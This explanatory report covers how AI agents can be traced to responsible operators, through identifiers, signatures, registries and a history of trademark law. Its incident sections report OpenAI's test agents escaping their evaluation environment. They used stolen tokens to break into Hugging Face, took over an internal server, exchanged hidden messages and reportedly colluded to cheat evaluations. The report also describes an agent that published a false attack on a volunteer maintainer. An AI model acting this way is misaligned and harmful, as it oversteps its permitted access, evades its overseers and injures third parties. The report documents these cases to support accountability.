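# Tracing AI agents to a responsible party: trademarks, certification marks, agent IDs, signatures and registries

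## What has to be known to trace an agent to someone responsible

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little human direction. Agents do much of their work on websites and computers that don't belong to the person who started them. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic no longer came from humans and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Some agents have done damage, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

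Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that after such an event, investigators need to establish which system acted and under whose authority. This work is called attribution, which means linking an observed action to the operator responsible for the agent that took it. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and controls its task and tools.

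### A shop with an unknown visitor

Suppose a small shop sells second-hand camera lenses online, and one Saturday its website stops responding. The server's log shows 200 page requests a second, compared with two or three on a busy day, and nearly all are for pages with prices. The owner wants to know whom to contact, who can stop the requests and who should pay for the lost sales.

The log contains little that helps trace the agent. Each line records the time, the page, the network address the request came from, and a short "user agent" text (the term is older than AI agents) that is supposed to name the visiting program. The network address belongs to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers, and the user agent text is "PriceHelper/2.1".

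That name is no evidence of who is visiting, because whoever writes the visiting program also fills in the field and can enter the name of an ordinary browser or a competitor's product, or leave it blank. The shop's server copies the text into the log without checking it. Newer formats made for agents can have the same weakness. Under A2A, a Google protocol through which agents find and call one another, each agent has an "Agent Card", a small file that lists its name, its skills and how to connect to it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of some 80 standards, papers and industry documents, observe that operators write these cards themselves, so a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes.

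### The chain behind one action

Several parties are involved in the 200 requests. A laboratory trained an AI model. A model provider, often the same company, hosts the model and charges for each call to it. The operator is a small firm that sells price alerts. It wrote instructions for the model, connected it to a web browser and put the resulting agent on sale. One of the firm's customers asked for a message when a certain lens became cheaper. The firm's software then started an instance, meaning one running copy of the agent, and the instance divided the job among 40 sub-agents, each of which requests five pages a second.

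| Link in the chain | In the shop's case | What its name would give the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The laboratory that trained the model | Very little, since thousands of unrelated firms may use the same model |
| Model provider | The company that hosts the model | A party that can suspend the right account, if someone can tell it which account that is |
| Operator | The price-alert firm | A party to write to, which can correct the instructions and stop every copy |
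| User | The customer who wants a lens | A person who can cancel one request and probably knows nothing of the overload |
| Instance | The copy at work for that customer | The process to shut down, but no person or company |
| Sub-agent | One of the 40 page-readers | One fortieth of the traffic |

Identifying the party at one link does not identify the parties at the others. If the owner learns which model the agent uses, the operator remains unknown until the model provider searches its records, which it may have no duty to do for a stranger. There may also be no provider, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on a private machine. The developer then has no oversight of the model's use, and no outside company holds an account or a log.

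A log that identifies the user can still hide the agent and the firm behind it. If a customer has given the agent their password for a shop, the shop's log shows only the customer signing in. *Back to the Future*, by officials at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice as common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability.

Engineers who design identity systems face the same ambiguity. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model (the trained parameters), an agent (the instructions and tools added to the model), a workload (one process on one machine at one moment) and a delegation (the permission that the process carries from a person or company). One agent in this sense may run as thousands of workloads at once. Participants at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's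 technical standards, discussed a similar confusion in OAuth, a standard that lets a program get permission to use a service on someone's behalf. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, and Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that people who use OAuth have been imprecise about whether that identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it.

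### Four separate questions

People who ask for "agent identity" may want to know whether something is an AI, which agent it is, who is responsible for it, or what it is allowed to do.

Whether the visitor is an AI is not very important to the shop, because an ordinary script could overload the site just as well and the owner would want to stop that too. It matters more to a business that has different rules for people and agents. However, NIST's officials say that businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from a human, especially when the two share a password.

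The owner needs an identifier to say which agent it is. An identifier is a string that refers to only one agent, instance or operator. The owner could use a reliable identifier to block the agent, recognise it when it returns and identify it in a complaint. The string doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a car's license plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets a registry find a responsible person.

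Tracing an agent has to lead to someone with legal standing. An agent has none of its own under current law, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and cannot be billed or appear in court. Liability law then determines which of the named parties must pay.

Authorisation, which determines what an agent may do, is separate from authentication, which checks that a party is who it says it is. If the shop allows price checks once a minute, an agent can break that rule even when the shop knows who is behind it, and an anonymous agent can follow it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), puts identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings, each with its own list of open problems. Flanagan points out that knowing which software is making a request is little help in deciding whether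 to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

A practical reason to keep these questions apart is users' privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and arrives in time for a job interview that the person's employer does not know about. If every service along the way sees the same identifier, those services can combine what they know about the traveller. The shop's owner needs a way to reach the operator but has almost no use for the name of the customer who wanted a lens, and a system that published that name would expose the customer needlessly.

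### How a signature replaces a claimed name with evidence

A digital signature is a code made with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose the price-alert firm signs its agent's requests. It generates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, its software condenses the text into a short number, called a digest, combines the digest with the secret key to produce a signature, and sends the signature with the request. The shop's server recomputes the digest from the text it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. The check fails if someone altered the text on the way or signed it with a different key.

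A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows why the shop can run this test without knowing the secret key. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. If the digest is 4, the firm calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The shop calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest. A forger without the secret key has to find a number whose cube leaves the remainder 4. This takes a minute on paper when dividing by 33, but real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits, for which no published method works in a practical time on today's computers.

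So far the shop knows only that the holder of a certain secret key signed the request. Anyone can generate a key pair and publish the public key under any name. To show that its key belongs to its name, the firm sends the public key and some proof of its name to a certificate authority. The authority checks the proof and issues a certificate, a statement signed by the authority that this key belongs to this name until a given date. Browsers and operating systems come with the public keys of the authorities they accept, so a program can check the certificate and then the request.

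A certificate's usefulness depends on what the authority checked. Most website certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a domain name. Such a certificate would give the shop's owner a web address to start from, but no company name or postal address.

Keys also get stolen, and a thief's signatures look exactly like the firm's. Once the firm reports the theft, the authority revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any longer. The thief's requests pass until the shop's software looks up that notice. One remedy is to issue credentials that expire quickly, as SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, does. Before issuing a credential, SPIFFE's software inspects the program requesting it, for example to see which account it runs under, so that a rogue program on the same machine can't get another program's credential just by asking.

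Many agents have much weaker credentials. An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to gain access to a service, and NIST's officials say that such keys "do not prove identity", since anybody who obtains the string can use it. A thief who steals a signature that covers the time and address of one request can't use it for the next. Yet according to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as parties with their own identity.

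A valid signature does not prove that the agent behaves well or that the key's holder is in control. Each of the 200 requests a second could carry a valid signature. An attacker can also steal the key or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads and then follows. The firm's key will sign whatever the agent does next. Otsuka and colleagues describe current methods as authenticating the container and not the content. This is a serious objection to treating a signature as a reason to trust an agent, but a weaker one to using signatures for attribution, because the shop's owner can still write to the firm, and the firm can still switch the agent off, whoever planted the instructions.

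### Why agents are harder to follow than people or goods

A person has only one body, which stays recognisable for a lifetime, and a manufactured product is a single object that its maker can stamp with a number. An agent is software, so anyone with access can copy it together with its key, and cryptographic tests cannot then distinguish the copies. Its behaviour does not identify it either, because the same input can lead it to different actions on different occasions.

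Developers can also fork an agent or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues argue that an identification scheme must record this genealogy and must work for agents whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry document, adds that an agent may update itself and may act for many users at once, whereas most identity systems assume a long-lived account with one human behind it. In the shop's case, the 40 sub-agents may have finished by Saturday evening. If so, no process is left to examine when the owner complains on Monday, and the sub-agents can be traced to the firm only if someone kept a record linking them to it.

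Tracing is also harder when a task passes between sub-agents at different companies. Suppose the price-alert firm's agent hands part of its job to a second firm's agent, which hands it to a third. Each computer checks the identity of the one that contacts it directly, so the shop sees only the third firm's agent. To trace the request back, the shop would need a signed record of every handover, ideally one that also shows no agent passed on more permission than it received. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the request back to the person who started it.

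### What official reviews say about the state of the field

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that identity frameworks for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would be effective or practical at scale. They listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as unsolved problems.

Official interest has grown a good deal since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes guidance from Singapore's regulator that identity management must extend to agents to "establish who holds accountability for each agent", and lists parallel efforts in the United States and China. NIST's February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). But the concept paper limits the first phase of NIST's project to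 agents that a business runs on its own systems. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the shop faces, for possible later work.

That choice reflects the state of the technology. NIST's officials consider existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE a sound starting point for agents inside a company. They describe the work on credentials that bind an agent to its user as still in its early phases for agents that consumers send to other people's websites. Large organisations have not finished the easier task of identifying their own agents either. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,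 2026) in October. In mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI), offered a summary of the public comments, and NCCoE was still asking for more. It had not yet published the practice guide that the concept paper names as the project's final product.

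## Two incidents in which the victims could not tell whose agent had acted

NIST has put off addressing the problem of agents from untrusted outside sources, but such agents caused two well-documented incidents in 2026. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which took about a week to learn whose they were. In February, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, Scott Shambaugh, and its operator came forward only anonymously.

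### Hugging Face and an intruder without a known owner

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. The company detected them, shut them out and replaced the passwords and access keys they had taken. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company had informed law enforcement. Its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which AI model the agents used. They thought it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. In fact, the agents came from an internal test of hacking ability in which OpenAI was running its own models with deliberately reduced safeguards.

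The two companies found this out in stages, which OpenAI later set out in a technical report.

| Date in July 2026 | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | AI agents had broken in, from an unknown source | Nothing of its own agents' part in the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI, a customer, wanted to know whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data | It might be one of the victims |
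| 19 | Nothing new about the source | Its test agents had behaved unexpectedly on its research network |
| 20 | The intruder was probably OpenAI's | The same |
| 21 | OpenAI's models were responsible | The same, and it told the public |

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. But the accounts behind those actions could mislead an investigator about whose agents they were. The agents had used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, and they had passed data through other companies' services. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had entered during the incident. The models had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, so an investigator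 who traced the activity to one of those accounts would have found another victim.

Hugging Face also had trouble proving who it was. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not tell whether the requests came from a victim investigating an attack or an attacker preparing one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work.

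### The credentials that no longer worked

OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating unusual activity on the research network, which a monitoring tool had flagged on 19 July. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and at first saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

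OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable because some of the credentials the agents used were public, so two unconnected intruders could both have found them. Hugging Face then supplied stronger evidence. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of a server from which OpenAI's test agents fetched software. A second intruder would be unlikely to leave all three traces.

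OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the exchange about credentials. Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI spoke about the incident on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. This was the first time company representatives had discussed it publicly, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a video of the talk to reconstruct the moment when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Willison dates OpenAI's earlier enquiry about its own data to 16 July, while the technical report dates it to 17 July.

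### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face since May, but the July intrusion did not begin then. On 13 May an agent that needed a missing file searched the site and tried a user's exposed access token. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens, created a repository (a folder for code or data) and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI says the 26 May activity was part of an unrelated research task and that it has no evidence connecting it to the incident Hugging Face disclosed. Because the agents were using customers' tokens, Hugging Face would have had little reason to suspect OpenAI on either day.

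OpenAI had better opportunities to notice. Around 26 May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were exchanging messages in the same way, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before agents got onto the internet again. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

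The agents had also been sharing one credential for that server, so it took OpenAI's other records to show which of them had done what. Two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, 2026). The investigators reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's own report attributes some actions to single agents, such as the reading of ten protected rows of a dataset by one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

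Once OpenAI knew that it was the operator, it could trace individual agents by searching its files. Hugging Face needed to know only who ran the server whose hostname appeared in its investigation. If it could have looked up the hostname and found a contact at OpenAI, the companies might have compared their evidence as early as 17 July, when they were already in touch about OpenAI's data. The delay mattered because OpenAI's tests continued after Hugging Face had contained the break-in, and on 19 July agents gained further control over OpenAI's own network.

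Identification would probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI did not intend these agents to have open access to the internet, so it had no reason to give them an identifier for use on other people's websites. Even with an identifier, the agents could have presented a stolen token instead. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before it knew the source, but it could not have the agents switched off by itself.

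### The maintainer and the anonymous operator

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. The project requires a human to take part in every submission and show that they understand the code, because AI-written contributions have taken up so much of the volunteers' time.

On 10 February an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib on GitHub, where the project's developers work. Its account was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki. Shambaugh declined the change because the agent's website described it as an AI agent and the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Some of the post's details were false, as Shambaugh (2026) explained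 the next day in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

It was easy to find out what kind of program had written the post. The agent's website said it ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Willison (2026) also noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on the agent's GitHub profile, a common sign of OpenClaw and its predecessors. None of this showed who operated the agent. Shambaugh observed that OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open-source models and that no central company can shut them down.

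With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected the agent's GitHub records and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The round-the-clock activity was good evidence that no person was typing each step, but it did not show who had started the agent or what instructions it had. Shambaugh also looked for a pattern in the times of day when the agent was active, but he thought the result mostly reflected when Americans were using GitHub, because the agent often responded to other people.

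He then appealed to the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and proposed a test of ownership. The person would send him a unique string of characters and then post the same string from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone with access to the account could do both. Like the price-alert firm's signatures, the test would have proved control without establishing the person's name.

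Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted an unsigned statement on the agent's blog. The person's ability to publish there supports the claim. According to the statement, the operator had set up MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to find and fix errors in scientific software, and gave it little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and had told the agent only to "act more professional" after people complained.

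Shambaugh could check very little of this. The operator had published the agent's "soul" document, a text file that defines its personality, and it matched most of a version that the agent had posted. But the operator controlled the blog and could have written both. Shambaugh was still unsure after the operator had spoken, and estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session.

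### What the companies behind the agent could have done

GitHub was in the best position to help, since it hosted the agent's account, the rejected code and the blog where the attack appeared. Its terms require a human to create each account, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for whatever happens under the account. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records companies' terms, found the email requirement still in place in May. If the operator followed the rules, GitHub had an email address for them. But an address can be valid without revealing a name, and although the terms make the account holder responsible to GitHub, they don't give someone harmed by the account any right to learn who the holder is.

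Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account soon became inactive. The operator also deleted the virtual machine and the rented server the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). This erased the agent's internal records, which would have been the best evidence of who had decided to write the attack.

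The model providers also had some of the evidence, but no single provider saw everything the agent did because the operator had switched between several companies' models. A provider that knew what to look for might still have recognised the attack in its logs, but Shambaugh did not know which providers to ask. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues have since developed a method of tracing agents through providers' logs in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026).

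Shambaugh did not know who was behind the GitHub account. A way to message that person would have let him request a shutdown, but the operator already knew about the complaints and kept the agent running for days. Knowing the operator's name would have added some pressure. Shambaugh makes this argument using another episode from the same week, in which the news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the site admitted the mistake, but nobody could hold MJ Rathbun's operator to account in that way.

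A name on the account would not have stopped the agent from writing the post, because nobody was checking its work. It might have made the operator more careful beforehand, though we can't tell from the statement or the logs. A name also would not have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters little to the victims, since people can use such agents for harassment either way. It would matter a good deal to anyone deciding how much to blame the operator.

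### Why one search ended with a name

Both victims recognised early that they were dealing with an AI agent, and both had detailed records of its actions. Neither traced it to its operator without the operator's help. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face for its own reasons and recognised its agents in the reply. MJ Rathbun's operator chose to speak after the story had spread widely, under no known obligation. If the operator had stayed silent, no one could have found the agent's owner.

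Staying silent would have been much harder for OpenAI than for a private person with a rented server. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and had the hostname of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI also had a security team, preserved files and outside investigators who could check its account. A private person has none of these and can erase the whole record in a few minutes.

The owner of the lens shop is closer to Shambaugh's position. An overloaded website is unlikely to attract the publicity that led MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward, and the price-alert firm may not know that its agent caused trouble. The shop also has no security team to reconstruct thousands of actions. An identifier would help the owner only if it led to the firm without a lucky match between two investigations and without the firm having to come forward.

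## Trademarks: how goods came to show their source

People who bought manufactured goods in medieval Europe often knew as little about who was responsible for them as the owner of the lens shop knows about who is responsible for PriceHelper. *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (Richardson, 2008) reports that they bought mostly from travelling merchants or at fairs that opened for a few days a year, and rarely knew who had made a pot that cracked. A buyer who did find out usually had to sue in the seller's home town, and the courts left the risk of a bad purchase with the buyer. Marks on goods later became the usual solution, but the earliest compulsory marks served the people who policed a trade and helped buyers only indirectly.

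### Marks that makers had to use

A guild was an association of craftsmen who practised one trade in one town. Its members shared a reputation, so one dishonest pewterer could reduce the others' sales. Richardson estimates that a pewterer could add lead to the alloy and cut costs by up to 20%, and leaded pewter looked the same as good pewter on the day of sale. The lead came out over the following years, turning the metal grey and poisoning the people who ate from it.

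Under the London pewterers' rules of 1348, three or four skilled members inspected everyone's alloy and workmanship. A member who sold bad pewter lost the goods the first time. The second time he also faced a punishment chosen by the mayor and aldermen, and the third time he had to leave the guild permanently. An expelled member lost his friends, his business contacts and the guild's help if he fell on hard times.

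Once a piece had left the workshop, inspectors could punish the right person only if they knew who had made it. Guilds therefore made their members put distinguishing marks on their goods, as the legal scholar Mark McKenna explains in an article that Beebe (2015) excerpts in the casebook *Trademark Law*. London's pewterers later kept an early registry in their hall, made up of metal plates on which members struck samples of their marks, so that an inspector could match the mark on a bad dish to a name.

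City officials kept a similar watch on bakers. In 1316, London officials had one baker drawn through the streets on a hurdle, a kind of wooden frame, for an underweight loaf. They put another, Alan de Lyndeseye, in the pillory for bread with good dough on the outside and bad dough inside, according to British History Online's *Memorials*. A 1912 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive describes a London bakers' court, with records from 1581 onwards, that forbade bakers to bake bread without their own brand or seal.

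Guild marks did little for the craftsmen who had to use them. Guilds banned competition between members, so a craftsman could not use his mark to win customers from other members. McKenna finds that craftsmen who objected to others copying their marks seem to have feared being punished for goods they had not made.

Merchants marked their bales and barrels for another purpose, to reclaim them after a shipwreck or theft. The mark showed who owned the goods, but the owner might have had no part in making them. Similarly, the network address in the lens shop's log shows which cloud company owns the computer, but the shop still has to find out who was using it.

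### How the mark became worth defending

Frank Schechter's *The Historical Foundations of the Law Relating to Trade-Marks* (1925), the best-known account of what happened next, argues that the craftsman's mark started as a liability and became an asset, especially in trades such as cloth and cutlery.

A mark can become valuable to its maker without anyone planning it. A buyer who is pleased with a knife looks for the same mark next time and may pay a little more for it. The cutler then has a reason not to sell bad knives, even when no inspector is coming, and a rival has a reason to copy the mark. The cutler therefore wants to put the mark on every knife and stop everyone else from using it.

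Historians disagree about when marks acquired this value. Karol (2023), a legal scholar, criticises Schechter for dismissing the signs of printers and artists as mere "marks of personality". His counterexample is the AD monogram of Albrecht Dürer, whose prints sold across Europe. In 1512 the council of Nuremberg ordered a foreigner who was selling prints with Dürer's monogram to remove it or lose the prints. He could apparently go on selling the copies without it, so the order protected the sign of the prints' source but not the pictures. Karol sees the main elements of a modern trademark case in this order and in a similar but poorly documented dispute in Venice.

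Robert Fredona and Teresa da Silva Lopes, whose research on Florentine firms appears in CORDIS's *Trademarks and branding in Renaissance Florence*, also think that marks had commercial value by the Renaissance and needed the state's protection. Belfanti (2018), in *Branding before the brand*, disagrees and finds early forms of the brand only in the eighteenth century.

Legal protection for marks varied by place. Italian industrial towns began to protect them in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, but Richardson writes that this protection did not reach far beyond the town. In England, he writes, a guild could sue someone who passed off inferior goods as its own, but not someone who made a perfect copy.

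Guilds therefore relied on features that were expensive to imitate, which Richardson calls "technological trademarks". Cloth-making towns used looms and frames of particular sizes, so merchants could recognise a town's cloth by its length and width. When merchants from Douai asked the king of England to admit cloth in their usual measurements, they explained that changing their equipment would be very expensive. Blades of Damascus steel had a wavy pattern that smiths elsewhere lacked the ore and the technique to reproduce. Even so, when researchers analysed swords that scholars had taken for typical Damascus blades, one in four was counterfeit.

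English judges were slow to take up trademarks. A report of a 1618 case, *Southern v. How*, mentions an earlier suit over a rival's use of a clothier's mark on badly made cloth. Schechter distrusted this report because other accounts of the case either omit the clothier or name the deceived customer as the plaintiff in the earlier suit. The historian John Baker later published several reports of that suit, *Sanford's Case* of 1584, though Lauriat (2024) observes that recent writers still repeat Schechter's doubts. In 1742 a judge refused to give a maker of playing cards the sole use of a "Great Mogul" stamp, largely because the claim rested on a royal monopoly.

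The law was much clearer by 1824, when a maker of shot-belts and powder-flasks won *Sykes v. Sykes*. His competitors had stamped their goods "Sykes Patent", as he did, and sold them to shops for resale as his. His own sales had fallen. Later in the century, English judges began to treat the mark itself as property, so its owner no longer had to prove fraud. The US Supreme Court also described trademarks as property in the *Trade-Mark Cases* of 1879. The Court struck down the first federal trademark laws because Congress had lacked the power to pass them, but owners kept their rights under state law.

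National registers date from the same period, and historians generally treat them as the start of the modern trademark, according to Duguid, Mercer and Lopes (2008).

### A source without a name

The Lanham Act of 1946 is the main US trademark statute. As it stands in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1127*, the act defines a trademark as a word, name, symbol or device that a person uses, or genuinely intends to use, in commerce. The mark must identify that person's goods, distinguish them from other people's, and "indicate the source of the goods, even if that source is unknown".

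The last six words mean that a buyer doesn't have to know which company a mark identifies. Someone buying a lens may recognise the name on the barrel without knowing which company owns it or which factory ground the glass. The buyer can still tell from the name that the lens comes from the same source as an earlier one that took sharp pictures. In a 1920 case about Coca-Cola, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the name meant "a single thing coming from a single source", and millions of people could rely on it without knowing anything about the company.

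If a lens catches fire, the buyer needs to know which company to contact. The US Patent and Trademark Office keeps a public register of trademarks, so anyone can look up a registered mark to find its owner. The register is incomplete because registration is optional. Federal law also protects unregistered marks, although registration brings considerable benefits (Beebe, *Trademark Law*, 2018). The owner listed for a mark is also not necessarily the product's manufacturer.

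The lens shop could use the same arrangement for its visitors. While PriceHelper behaves well, the owner only needs to know that today's PriceHelper comes from the same source as yesterday's. The owner needs the firm's name on the Saturday when the website stops responding, and could then look it up in a register. Some proposed identifiers for agents follow this pattern, with a pseudonym for daily use and a name on file.

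### What gives owners a reason to look after their marks

A register would be of little use if anyone could put any mark on anything. Public officials prevent some of this, but trademark law leaves most of the enforcement to owners, who watch the market and pay the lawyers because imitators take their customers. Under sections 32 and 43(a) of the Lanham Act, an owner can sue anyone whose use of a similar mark is likely to confuse buyers about where goods come from. Judges compare the marks and the goods, ask whether the two firms sell to the same people through the same channels, and look for evidence that buyers have mixed them up. Karol notes that the owner does not have to prove bad intent. A court can order the imitator to stop and to hand over its labels for destruction.

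That motive also limits what owners will do for anyone else. *Trademark and Unfair Competition Law* (Ginsburg, Litman and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute between two safe makers in the 1920s. Ely-Norris sold safes with an inner chamber that made them harder to blow open. Mosler sold safes without one, but put the same metal band around the door and falsely claimed that they had the chamber. Mosler's safes carried its own name, so nobody mistook them for Ely-Norris's. The Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that Ely-Norris had no claim unless it was the only maker of such safes, because the deceived buyers might otherwise have gone to another firm. The suit was about Ely-Norris's lost sales, so the harm to Mosler's customers was not enough to support it.

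Congress has since made false advertising of this kind unlawful, though a competitor still has to show lost sales or a damaged reputation. The Supreme Court stated in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a deceived consumer cannot sue under the Lanham Act. The Act's trademark provisions allow suits by "any person who believes that he or she is or is likely to be ...", but the Court read this to mean people with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales.

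An owner can also lose a mark by failing to supervise the firms licensed to use it. Many companies license their marks, and the U.S. Code allows for this with the term "related company", which means a firm that uses the mark on goods or services whose quality the owner controls. If the owner exercises no control, lawyers call the arrangement a naked license, and a court may decide that the owner has abandoned the mark.

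In *Barcamerica v. Tyfield Importers* (2002), an appeals court found that Barcamerica had given up its rights to the wine trademark Leonardo da Vinci by failing to control the quality of wine sold under it. Barcamerica had let a vineyard use the mark for a monthly fee. Their contracts had no provision for quality control, and Barcamerica relied on the vineyard's reputation and an occasional taste. The ruling came after Barcamerica sued the importer of an Italian wine with the same name. The judges thought it irrelevant whether the vineyard's wine was good, because drinkers were entitled to assume that someone was checking it and nobody at Barcamerica was.

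A brand's owner may also have to pay for harm caused by products that carry the brand. Under the apparent manufacturer doctrine in American law, a firm that sells another company's product as its own is liable as if it were the manufacturer. Courts have extended some responsibility to firms that only license their names. In *Kennedy v. Guess* (2004), a man was hurt when a Guess-branded umbrella, supplied by another company under license, came apart. Indiana's Supreme Court held that a licensor like Guess could be liable in proportion to its part in designing, advertising, making and distributing the product. An injured person can therefore start with the company whose brand is on the product and leave the companies involved to divide the damages among themselves.

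### When the product leads to nobody

European Union Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products includes a rule for cases where the injured person cannot find the product's maker. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

A person with a claim turns first to the manufacturer, which includes any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, or, if neither exists, to the firm that stored and shipped the product. If the person can't identify any of these within the EU, they can ask the distributor that sold the product. The distributor is then liable itself unless it names one of them or its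 own supplier within one month. The directive's 1985 predecessor had a similar rule, but set the deadline only as "a reasonable time". The new rule can also apply to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think that the marketplace itself was supplying the product.

A shopkeeper who must pay for a faulty kettle unless they can name the supplier has good reason to keep the supplier's invoice. The rule therefore leads sellers at each step of the supply chain to keep records, and the injured person doesn't need to know how the chain is organised.

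The directive expressly treats software as a product, so it can apply to an AI agent. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which would generally protect volunteers who publish an agent program. The directive would not help the lens shop, because only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. It does not cover a shop's lost sales. It also does not require the cloud company whose address appears in the shop's log to name its customer within a month or pay in the customer's place.

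### False marks

None of this has stopped counterfeiting. *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025*, a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), estimated that international trade in counterfeit goods was worth $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3% of world imports. Counterfeits made up an estimated 4.7% of imports into the EU. These estimates are extrapolated from customs seizures, so their accuracy depends on how well seized goods represent the rest. They also exclude fakes made and sold within one country.

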